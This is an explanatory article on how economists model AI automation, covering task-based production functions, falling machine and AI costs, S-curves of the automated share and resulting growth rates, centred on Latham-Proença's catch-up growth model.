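# How economists model AI automation: from falling machine costs to an S-curve of automated tasks to economic growth rates

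## The question and the basic concepts

Economists who model AI automation want to know how fast an economy grows as machines take over more of its production. Many use a task model, in which output comes from combining many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The central quantity is the automation share f, the fraction of all tasks that machines perform. A rule about costs determines how f rises over time, and a second rule converts each value of f into a yearly growth rate. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) combines the two rules in a scenario where growth in the leading economies climbs from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years.

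### Growth, capital and labour

A growth rate is the percentage by which output, or income per person, rises in a year. Each year's growth builds on the year before, so modest differences in the rate become large differences in income over time. With continuous compounding, an economy's doubling time in years is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by its growth rate, which gives about 35 years at 2% and about 4 years at 18%. Over 15 years, income rises by 35% at 2% growth and grows to almost 15 times its starting level at 18%. Recent growth has been far below 18%. In World Bank data for 2016–2024 that Latham-Proença cites, output per person grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States and 5.3% in China, and shrank by 0.3% a year in Sub-Saharan Africa.

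Production needs labour (L), the work people do, and capital (K), the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and other durable equipment, including robots and data centres. Each year, an economy invests a share s of its output Y in new capital, while a fraction δ of its existing capital wears out, or depreciates. Its capital therefore changes by sY − δK a year. For example, if an economy has capital worth 300, produces 100 a year, invests 25 and loses 15 (5% of its capital) to depreciation, its capital grows by 10, or 3.3%. Its gross growth, which leaves out depreciation, is 25, or 8.3%.

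Investment alone has diminishing returns. A bakery with ten ovens and two bakers gains little from an eleventh oven, and an economy with a fixed number of workers gains less from each additional machine. Automation matters for growth because it loosens this limit. Once machines can also do the bakers' work, the bakery can make more bread by adding machines.

### Tasks and the automation share

A task is a piece of work whose result is the same whether a person or a machine does it. Latham-Proença's examples are driving a truck, welding a joint and filing taxes. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. If all tasks are ordered from 0 to 1, starting with those where machines have the greatest advantage, a single boundary, f, separates the machines' tasks from the people's. At f = 0.4, machines do 40% of the tasks.

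"Machines" here includes far more than AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe AI as the latest form of automation, a process that began at least 200 years ago and included steam engines, electricity and computer chips. The automation share, f, was therefore well above zero before the current wave of AI. The newly automated share, u = (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀), measures only the automation since a chosen starting point, when the automation share was f₀. If f₀ is 0.4 and f later reaches 0.7, then u is 0.5, which means machines have taken over half of the tasks that people still did at the start.

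Most published figures on AI use measure something other than the automation share. Suppose a tax office has 100 equally important tasks. Older software already does 30 of them. AI could do another 50, but staff use it as an aid in 20, and it has fully taken over only 5. A statistician could truthfully report that AI can do half of the office's work, or that the office uses AI. The automation share is 35%, which counts the 30 tasks done by older software and the 5 that AI has taken over.

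AI does far less at work than it theoretically could. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which takes the tasks that language models could in theory speed up and tracks how much people use AI to automate them at work. Fortune (2026), reporting on this research by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, noted that AI could theoretically cover most tasks in fields such as business, law and office administration, but that its use in most sectors was a fraction of this.

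Assistance also differs from automation. A nurse who prepares documentation with AI still does the task, perhaps faster, and economists call this augmentation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that in a U.S. Census Bureau survey run between November 2025 and January 2026, 66% of AI users relied on it solely to augment tasks, and only 2% of firms reported AI-related job decreases. Even where AI is used heavily, it can automate much less work than it assists with. By August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's own AI research and development involved AI as a collaborator or leader, but AI led the work from end to end, under supervision, in only 26%, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. The 26% figure, up from less than 1% in February, is much closer to an automation share for that activity.

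Counts of AI-using firms are the least direct measure of f, since a firm counts in full whether it uses AI for one task or a thousand. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI hovered between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Much of the difference arises because large firms employ most people and are also the most likely to use AI.

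Survey wording also affects measured adoption. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that the share of firms with at least 250 employees answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and then to about 41% in October. Because the question changed during the first increase, that increase can't be used to measure faster adoption, but the wording stayed the same during the later one. Even when many firms use AI, they may automate little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, while nine in ten executives reported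 no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

### From tasks to output

A production function is a formula that gives total output from the amounts of work done. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard choice in economics, raises each amount to a power and multiplies the results. For a bread business with two equally important tasks, baking (a) and delivery (b), output is Y = √(a × b). With 100 units of each, output is 100. If new ovens quadruple baking and delivery stays the same, output only doubles, to √(400 × 100) = 200. If deliveries stop, output is zero no matter how much the firm bakes.

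The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, σ equals one, so if baking becomes 1% cheaper relative to delivery, firms use 1% more of it relative to delivery, and the split of spending between the two doesn't change. A more general formula, Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ) with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, allows other values of σ. Under this formula, the bread business produces the following amounts when delivery stays at 100.

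| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with baking at 400 | Output with baking at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 198 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 225 | 3,025 |

At σ = 0.5, output can never pass 200, because delivery limits it. Economists call a task like delivery a weak link. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in baking raises output only tenfold. The value of σ therefore strongly affects how much an economy gains from automating most of its tasks and leaving a few to people.

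Latham-Proença uses Cobb-Douglas for the whole list of tasks. Spreading the capital stock evenly over the machines' tasks gives K/f for each. Spreading labour over the rest gives AL/(1 − f), where A is the productivity of a worker. Total output is then

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

With K = 400 and AL = 100, in arbitrary units, output is 341 at f = 0.4 and 400 at f = 0.5. The same machines and workers produce 17% more because capital, which is plentiful, covers more of the tasks, and labor, which is scarce, is concentrated on fewer.

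The automation share, f, is also the exponent on capital, which is its main link to growth. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 32% when f is 0.4, by 74% when f is 0.8 and by 100% when f is 1. Economists call this last case an AK economy. Its output is proportional to its stock of machines, so it can keep growing just by building more of them.

In a competitive Cobb-Douglas economy, f also equals capital's share of income. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* describes a separate set of scenarios from Anthropic that begin with about 60% of output going to labour and 40% to capital. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, that split would put today's automation share near 0.4. This estimate depends on the assumption that σ is one, and Latham-Proença's calculation does not need a value for f₀.

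### Origins of the task model

Latham-Proença traces the basic idea back at least to Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Zeira studied inventions that save labour but require more capital, and showed that only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the differences between countries. Aghion and colleagues restate Zeira's model in terms of tasks. If α is the share of automated tasks and general technology improves at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α). With g at 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles growth from 1.5% to 3%. They also point out that this result fits the evidence poorly, since automation advanced throughout the 20th century, yet US growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of it.

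The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to computers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He first modelled a simple economy in which machines become able to replace labour in general and computer prices halve every two years, and found that world growth would rise from 4.3% to 45% a year. He then ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, with computers taking over jobs further up the ranking as they get cheaper. In one calculation, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. That speed depends on people's advantage being only three times greater at the 75% mark than at the 25% mark, and on output per person growing by 22% a year in the meantime.

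Later work tried to reconcile automation with steady growth. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), inventors create new tasks for people as well as automating old ones. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks, so the two kinds of invention can stay in balance. Aghion and colleagues (2019) instead set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, yet growth stays steady because the tasks still left to people limit total output.

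### The Latham-Proença model

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published Latham-Proença's technical note in August 2026 with an online calculator and a blog post, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*. Latham-Proença makes grants at the funder to speed up growth in poorer countries, and built the model to estimate what faster AI adoption there would be worth. Its central estimate is that low- and middle-income countries outside China, which have 5.4 billion people, would gain about $42.6 trillion in present-value income for each year they cut from their delay in adopting AI.

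The estimate assumes a strong takeoff, in which AI greatly accelerates growth in the leading economies and robots come to do most physical work. Latham-Proença concedes that if AI adds only tenths of a percentage point to growth, as most mainstream economists expect, the exercise is "just a thought experiment".

The model has three steps. First, as machine costs fall, machines become cheaper than people at one task after another, and the share of tasks that are automated rises along an S-curve. Second, a formula converts each level of automation into a growth rate. Third, the model compounds these growth rates to calculate income. With the central inputs, growth in the leading economies averages nearly 9% a year over the transition, and their income rises to about 3.7 times its starting level, compared with 1.35 times under steady 2% growth. Poorer economies follow the same automation path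 some years later.

The first step mainly explains the curve's shape. Latham-Proença does not think anyone can measure machine costs or task difficulty well enough to derive the length and end point of the transition, and so sets them directly.

| Input | Central value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth rate (g₀) | 2% a year | Growth in the leading economies before the transition |
| Transition length (T) | 15 years | Time from the start of the automation wave to its end, whenever it starts |
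| Automation ceiling (f_max) | 100% | Newly automated share at the end of the transition |
| Full-automation growth rate (g_full) | 18% a year | Growth once production needs people for no task |
| Depreciation rate (δ) | 5% a year | Fraction of capital that wears out |
| Adoption lag (D) | 10 years | Delay before poorer economies reach the same automation share |

Separating these inputs makes it easier to see where people disagree. A reader who doubts that machines will take over nearly everything within 15 years can lower the ceiling or lengthen the transition. A reader who accepts full automation but expects machines to be costly to build, or expects land and energy to run short, can lower the 18%.

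## How falling machine costs decide which tasks are automated

### The cost rule

To find the cheaper way of doing a task, a firm compares unit costs, meaning what it costs to do the task once. A person's unit cost is the wage divided by productivity, so a clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs $3 an invoice. A machine's unit cost is its rental price divided by productivity. A system that costs $40 an hour and processes 20 invoices an hour costs $2 an invoice, and the firm automates the task. If w is the wage, R the rental price, and A_L and A_K the productivity of people and machines at task i, the firm chooses the machine when

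R / A_K(i) ≤ w / A_L(i).

High wages alone don't lead to automation. If the clerk processed 20 invoices an hour for the same $30, each would cost $1.50 and the clerk would keep the work.

The rental price is what a machine costs per hour or year of use, including for a firm that owns it. An owner gives up interest on the purchase price and loses money as newer machines make the old one less valuable. In Hanson's 2001 model, which ignores wear and tear, the yearly rental price is the purchase price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices fall. At an interest rate of 5%, a $1,000 computer must earn $50 a year if computer prices are stable, but about $400 if they halve every two years. Rapid progress therefore gives buyers a reason to wait, but the rental price still falls as fast as the purchase price if the interest rate and the rate of progress stay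 constant.

### Exponential cost decline

Latham-Proença adds time to the cost rule with a formula for the unit cost of a machine:

machine cost of task i in year t = ω × κᵢ × e^(−λt).

Here κᵢ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the yearly rate at which machine costs fall, and ω is a local cost wedge for anything that makes machines expensive or ineffective in a particular country, such as tariffs or unreliable power. On the labour side, the model uses a single unit cost, c, for the whole country. A firm automates task i once

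κᵢ ≤ (c/ω) × e^(λt).

The right-hand side is a threshold that rises every year. Machines do every task whose difficulty is below the threshold, and the automation share, f, is the fraction of tasks they do.

Suppose a task costs ten times as much by machine as by hand, and machine costs halve every three years. The annual rate of decline, λ, is then (ln 2)/3, or 0.231, and the machine becomes cheaper after (ln 10)/0.231, or about ten years. A task that starts out 100 times as expensive by machine takes about 20 years, only twice as long, because machine costs fall by a factor of ten about every ten years.

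If machine costs halve every three years, they halve five times over the 15 years of Latham-Proença's transition, and machines can then profitably do tasks that were once up to 32 times too expensive to automate. Full automation within the transition would require that no task starts out more than 32 times too expensive. The three-year halving time is an illustration rather than a measurement, and Latham-Proença uses it to check whether other inputs are plausible.

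The formula describes costs only during the transition, since the price of physical machines can't fall towards zero forever. It also assumes that firms switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper, with no one-off cost of installing it or reorganising work around it.

### Hanson's border job

Hanson's ranking of jobs uses the same basic mechanism, but wages change as automation proceeds. People's advantage in a job, a, is the number of computers needed to match one person. A border job, b, separates the jobs done by computers from those done by people. In the border job, a person costs as much as the computers needed to match them, so a worker's wage equals a(b) times the rental price of a computer. If it takes 50 computers to match one person in that job, the wage equals the rent on 50 computers.

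Wages also depend on how many jobs people still hold. Hanson's economy is Cobb-Douglas, so workers' total pay is proportional to output and to their share of jobs, 1 − b. Combining the two conditions gives

a(b) / (1 − b) ∝ output per person / computer rental price.

This relation explains Hanson's four-year move from 25% to 75% of jobs. Under Hanson's assumptions, a(b) triples over that range. The fall in 1 − b from 0.75 to 0.25 triples the left-hand side again. The total increase is ninefold, and ln 9 = 2 ln 3, or about 2.20.

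On the right-hand side, output per person grows by 22% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The ratio therefore grows at 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57 a year, and the transition takes 2.20 / 0.57, or 3.9 years.

The same formula gives much longer transitions under other assumptions. If output per person grows by 2% a year, the transition takes six years. With Hanson's growth rate, but if people's advantage increases a hundredfold between the two marks, it takes ten years.

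### How wages respond

Half of the 2.20 in Hanson's calculation comes from the response of wages. As computers take over jobs, workers' share of output falls by two thirds. Output per person more than doubles in 3.9 years, but wages still fall by about 22%. Cheaper labour slows automation. If wages had stayed constant, the border would have moved from 25% to 75% in 3.2 years rather than 3.9.

Rising wages make automation happen sooner. The task for which machines initially cost ten times as much as workers is automated after ten years if labour costs are fixed, after 8.2 years if they rise by 5% a year, and after 12.7 years if they fall by 5% a year. Only wages relative to productivity matter, so a pay rise that matches an increase in the worker's output doesn't affect the timing.

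Automation can raise or lower total wages, depending partly on how much investment accompanies it. In the earlier example of a Cobb-Douglas economy with 400 units of capital and 100 of labour, raising the automation share from 0.4 to 0.5 increases output from 341 to 400. Total wages fall from 205 to 200 because workers receive 50% of output instead of 60%. If the economy also builds 100 more units of capital, output reaches 447 and total wages rise to 224.

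Automation also raises the rental price of machines. In the same example, before the extra investment, the yearly return on a unit of capital rises from 0.34 to 0.50 as firms find more uses for a fixed stock of machines. This higher price slows further automation until investment catches up.

Hanson finds that long-run wages depend on whether people's advantage over machines has an upper limit. If it does, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If the advantage keeps growing quickly enough towards the last jobs to be automated, wages can continue to rise.

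Latham-Proença's cost formula leaves out this feedback by keeping the unit cost of labour fixed, even though income in the scenario rises to 3.7 times its starting level. If labour costs rose with income, machines would take over tasks sooner than the formula implies. The omission doesn't change the calculator's results, because Latham-Proença sets the length of the transition directly.

### When automation raises productivity

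A firm that switches to a machine at the moment when costs are equal saves nothing that day. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that the same is true of the whole economy. If costs change smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital. The gain comes later, because the task now benefits from the faster improvement of machines:

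productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the US industries they studied improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Because capital receives about 35% of income, this gap adds about one percentage point a year to baseline productivity growth, which comes from people's own improvement and all other sources.

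Suppose a task costs $10 whether a person or a machine does it on the day of the switch, and wages and rental prices then stay constant. If the machine improves 3 percentage points a year faster than the person, it is 26% cheaper than the person after ten years. If its cost instead halves every three years relative to the person's, it is 90% cheaper. Early surveys may therefore find little effect on productivity even where automation will eventually matter a great deal. This could partly explain why nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect, although limited use of AI could too.

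Automation can bring large immediate gains when machine costs fall suddenly. If a new AI model can do a task for one cent that no machine could do at any price the month before, a firm saves nearly the whole labour cost at once. The result for smooth automation may therefore describe AI less well than it describes the gradual improvement of tractors or machine tools.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that tasks never return from machines to people. The cost rule alone doesn't guarantee this, because firms would have a reason to hire people again if wages fell faster than machine costs.

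### Partial automation of a task

The cost rule assumes that either a person or a machine does the whole of each task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) instead let firms choose how accurate their AI system is. A more accurate system saves more labour, but each further gain in accuracy needs disproportionately more data, computation or model size, so the last few percentage points can cost more than all the earlier ones together.

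For example, suppose a factory pays workers $100,000 a year to inspect parts. An AI system that does 80% of the work costs $20,000 a year, one that does 95% costs $50,000, and one that does all of it costs $150,000. With the remaining labour included, the totals are $40,000, $55,000 and $150,000. The factory spends the least by automating 80% of the inspection and keeping people for the difficult cases.

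Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations and surveyed 3,778 people about the accuracy that particular jobs require. A small system could replace 80% of the labour of sorting images into two categories, while one with four times the data, five times the training steps and 20 times the model size could replace 91%. With 500 categories, the same systems could replace 35% and 75%.

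They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. The results depend heavily on how many users share the cost of developing a system.

| Who shares one AI system | Fully automated | Partly automated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| All firms in the economy that do the task | 95.8% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

*Share of pay for visual work that is worth automating, as estimated by Li and colleagues.*

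Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this much more strongly where each firm needs its own system than where many firms can share one, because sharing makes the last gains in accuracy affordable. In the factory example, if 100 identical factories split the development costs, full automation costs each $1,500, less than either partial option.

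The estimates cover only visual work. Even with one system shared across the economy, computer vision would automate work that accounts for less than 4% of all pay. The calculation also holds wages and computing costs fixed, although cheaper computing would make high accuracy more affordable.

A task model can represent partial automation by dividing tasks more finely. For example, inspecting parts could be split into sorting the clear cases and judging the doubtful ones, where the second task has a much higher machine cost. The automation share then rises when machines take over the clear cases, even though no inspector's job has disappeared.

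### The falling price of AI

Several researchers have measured how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.6 and a halving time of just over three months.

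Some costs have fallen even faster. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) highlights an example from the same research that uses GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at a cost of about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

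Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that costs fell somewhat more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Costs fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

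*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a far lower figure. Its price index combines 21,024 list prices for AI models with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token, the small unit of text providers charge for, fell by about 40% a year at constant capability (95% interval, 10% to 59%). All of the decline came in 2025. Providers rarely cut the prices of existing models, so nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

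Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, whereas Zhu's index tracks list prices across the market. Roodman also measures the cost of answering a question, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. Zhu's data don't establish that the cost of a completed task has fallen, but they include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in the Epoch AI data, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate.

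The cost rule uses the cheapest machine that can do the task adequately, which favours Roodman's approach. But it is hard to tell which machines can. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and a high score on science questions doesn't show that a model can do a scientist's work. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks used to anchor the capability scale may have leaked into training data. Leaving out those six reduces the estimated fall in token prices to between 29% and 32% a year, depending on the statistical method.

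Price matters only once a machine can do the task. Redwood Research estimated how often AI systems complete tasks of different lengths, and how often they do so for a small fraction of what a person would cost. As tasks got longer, the systems succeeded less often, but their successes were more likely to cost that little. On long tasks, reliability may therefore be a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Why one rate of decline is hard to defend

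Even for software, λ isn't constant. The Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in the Epoch AI research, the cost of a new top score falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. These rates amount to a 75-fold and a fivefold decline a year. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, so new abilities tend to be expensive at first and then get cheaper quickly.

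None of these studies measures the cost of robots. A useful estimate would need to track the cost of completing a physical task to a fixed standard, which depends on the robot's speed, reliability, maintenance and supervision as well as its purchase price. Latham-Proença also offers no estimate for robots, and argues that quality-adjusted costs are hard to compare across software, robots and the other equipment they need.

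The prices of some components partly indicate how fast machine costs are falling. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which means the cost of computing fell by about a third a year over roughly nine years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of AI has fallen 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, which many mobile robots use. If that ratio compares continuous rates, batteries get about 13% cheaper each year.

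The table shows how long it would take at each of these rates to automate a task that starts out ten times too expensive, if labour costs stay fixed and machine costs fall as fast as the price in question.

| Price measured | Yearly decline | λ | Time to automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 2.6 | 11 months |
| AI at a fixed test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6–2.3 | 12–17 months |
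| AI tokens at fixed capability (Zhu) | 40% | 0.51 | 4.5 years |
| Computing on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 33% | 0.40 | 5.7 years |
| Three-year halving time (Latham-Proença's illustration) | 21% | 0.23 | 10 years |
| Lithium batteries (Roodman and Bye) | 13% | 0.14 | 16 years |

Many physical tasks need both AI and machinery, and the part that gets cheaper more slowly soon makes up most of the cost. Suppose a warehouse robot costs $10 an hour, $1 for the AI and $9 for the machine. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would reduce the total by only 9%. Even if the AI were free, the robot would still cost $9 an hour, and that could fall only as fast as the cost of the machine.

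Hanson dealt with a similar problem in 2001 by separating hardware from software. In that version of the model, hardware gets cheaper rapidly while software costs as much as other capital, so jobs that need a lot of software benefit less from falling hardware prices. Recent evidence suggests the reverse for language models, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute more of the fall in costs to algorithms than to hardware.

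The order in which tasks are automated also depends on how fast machine costs fall for each task. At Roodman's rate, an office task that starts out 100 times too expensive to automate becomes worth automating in less than two years. A physical task that starts out only twice too expensive takes almost five years if its machine costs fall as slowly as battery prices. If machine costs halved every three years for both tasks, the physical task would be automated first, after three years, and the office task after 20.

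## Why the automation share is drawn as an S-curve

Under the cost rule, each task has a date on which machines become cheaper than people. If most of these dates fall near the middle of the transition, with some much earlier and some much later, the automation share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Latham-Proença gives two reasons to expect this S-shape: tasks differ in difficulty, and technologies spread from one user to the next. Both lead to the same equation but have different implications when costs or wages change.

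### From task difficulty to a logistic curve

When machine costs fall exponentially, the logarithm of the threshold rises in a straight line, by λ a year. In logarithms, a firm automates task i once

ln κᵢ ≤ λt + ln c − ln ω,

where c is the unit cost of labour and ω is the local cost wedge.

Latham-Proença assumes that log difficulty follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has slightly fatter tails. If its midpoint is μ and its spread is ν, the fraction of tasks below any value x is 1/(1 + e^(−(x − μ)/ν)). Putting the right-hand side of the cost condition in place of x gives the automation share,

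f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λt + ln c − ln ω − μ)/ν)),

which is a logistic function of time. It passes one half when the threshold reaches the difficulty of the median task.

The same formula gives the length of the transition. The share is 5% when (x − μ)/ν equals −ln 19, because 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05, and 95% when it equals ln 19. Between these two marks the threshold has to rise by 2ν ln 19. At λ a year, this takes

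2ν ln 19 / λ ≈ 5.9 ν/λ years.

The automated share rises from 5% to 95% in the time it takes machine costs to fall from the level that automates the 5% task to the level that automates the 95% task. If the 95% task is 32 times as difficult as the 5% task, and machine costs halve every three years, the rise takes 15 years and ν is about 0.59. If it is 1,000 times as difficult, the rise takes 30 years. At the 13-fold yearly decline that Roodman found in the cost of AI at a fixed test score, even the 1,000-fold range would take only 2.7 years.

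Halving the spread has the same effect on the curve as doubling the rate of cost decline, so we can infer only the ratio of the two from the length of a transition. On a logistic distribution, Hanson's assumption that people's advantage triples between the 25% and 75% marks would correspond to a ν of 0.5 and a 19-fold range between the 5% and 95% marks. That is fairly close to the 32-fold range above, but both figures are illustrations rather than measurements of actual tasks.

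### The curve in the calculator

A logistic function never quite reaches zero or one. Latham-Proença therefore cuts off both tails and stretches the rest, so that the newly automated share starts at zero and ends at the automation ceiling:

u(t) = f_max × [S(6(t/T − ½)) − S(−3)] / [S(3) − S(−3)], with S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The 6 is the 5.9 from the width formula, rounded. For year 5 of a 15-year transition, 6(5/15 − ½) is −1, and S(−1) is 0.2689. Subtracting S(−3), which is 0.0474, and dividing by 0.9051 gives 0.24. The table shows the full path with a ceiling of 100%. Its last row assumes machines already did 40% of all tasks at the start.

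| Year | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly automated share (u) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Automation share (f) if f₀ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |

In the middle five years, machines take over about half of the tasks. The pace peaks at 11 percentage points a year in year 7.5. Because the formula cuts off the tails, the pace jumps from zero to about 2 points a year at the start of the transition and drops from about 2 points to zero at the end.

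The other inputs rescale this curve. A ceiling of 50% halves every value of u, so machines have taken over 12% of the tasks by year 5. A 30-year transition doubles the time it takes to reach each value.

The S-shape applies only to the tasks that people still do at the start. Suppose instead that a single logistic distribution covered all tasks, including those automated long ago, and that the starting automated share, f₀, were 0.4. The pace of a logistic curve is proportional to f(1 − f), which would be 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Automation would therefore slow down over most of the remaining path. The slow start in the calculator requires the further assumption that few of the remaining tasks are just beyond the reach of today's machines.

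### Other distributions of difficulty

Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, examines a general model in which people adopt a product when an outside force, such as its falling price, crosses their personal threshold. The model can fit any rising curve if the thresholds and price path are chosen to suit it, so Young concludes that it has no predictive power without more knowledge of both.

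If machine costs fall at a constant rate, the pace of automation in any year is proportional to the number of tasks at the current threshold. The automated share follows an S-curve if the distribution of log difficulty is bell-shaped, and a straight line if it is uniform. If the easiest tasks are the most numerous, automation is fastest at the start and slows from then on.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how much the choice of curve matters. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs. In their model, the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially, much as computer chips have improved. They compare four scenarios, starting with machines doing about 61% of tasks.

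In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. Machines take over a constant 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so half of today's human tasks would still be left after 69 years. Output grows at about 2% a year.

The two AGI scenarios assume an upper limit on task complexity because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Machines reach that limit after 20 years in the baseline scenario and five in the aggressive one, matching the range that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The fraction of initially human tasks that people still do in year t is (1 − t/T)^β, where T is 20 or 5. Korinek and Suh set β to one, so the newly automated share rises linearly, by 5 or 20 percentage points a year. No value of β produces an S-curve, because automation slows throughout if β is above one and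 speeds up throughout if it is below one.

The fourth scenario combines the two kinds of distribution. A burst of automation takes over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail of tasks remains, for example because of laws or customs. The table compares all four scenarios with Latham-Proença's curve. For the fourth, half of the remaining tasks belong to the five-year burst and half to the long tail, a split chosen for illustration.

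| Newly automated share after | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, T = 15 (Latham-Proença) | 24% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Business as usual (Korinek and Suh) | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Baseline AGI (Korinek and Suh) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Aggressive AGI (Korinek and Suh) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Burst, then long tail (equal halves) | 52% | 55% | 57% | 59% |

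The S-curve and the baseline AGI scenario are almost level in year 5 but 26 points apart by year 10. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while in the aggressive one they collapse after about three years. They also collapse after a burst of automation, but start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again.

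Korinek and Suh show that falling machine costs alone don't produce an S-curve. The S-curve could still be right, because they chose these distributions to explore possible futures and did not estimate them from data on tasks.

### Contagion

The second argument for an S-curve comes from the history of technology. In the Coefficient Giving blog post, Latham-Proença writes that this is "basically how all technologies spread", citing a review of diffusion research by Geroski from 2000. The technical note connects this pattern to contagion, in which the pace is proportional to f(1 − f):

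df/dt = r × f × (1 − f).

Epidemic models of diffusion assume that people adopt a technology after hearing about it from someone who already uses it. At first there are few users to learn from, and near the end there are few people left to persuade, so the technology spreads fastest when half have adopted it. The share of adopters follows a logistic function over time. This curve is identical to the one from the cost threshold if its rate r equals λ/ν, which is about 0.39 per year for a move from 5% to 95% in 15 years.

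Epidemic models produce an S-curve only if users learn mainly from each other. Young also considers the case where people hear about a technology only from outside sources, such as advertising. Adoption is then fastest at the start and slows from then on. The same happens if everyone already knows about the technology but some people put off adopting it.

Contagion is easier to picture among firms than among tasks. A firm can copy a competitor's automated warehouse, but automating warehouses doesn't directly lead anyone to automate tax returns. The equation applies to the automation share only if there is some link between tasks, such as engineers reusing the same methods and software.

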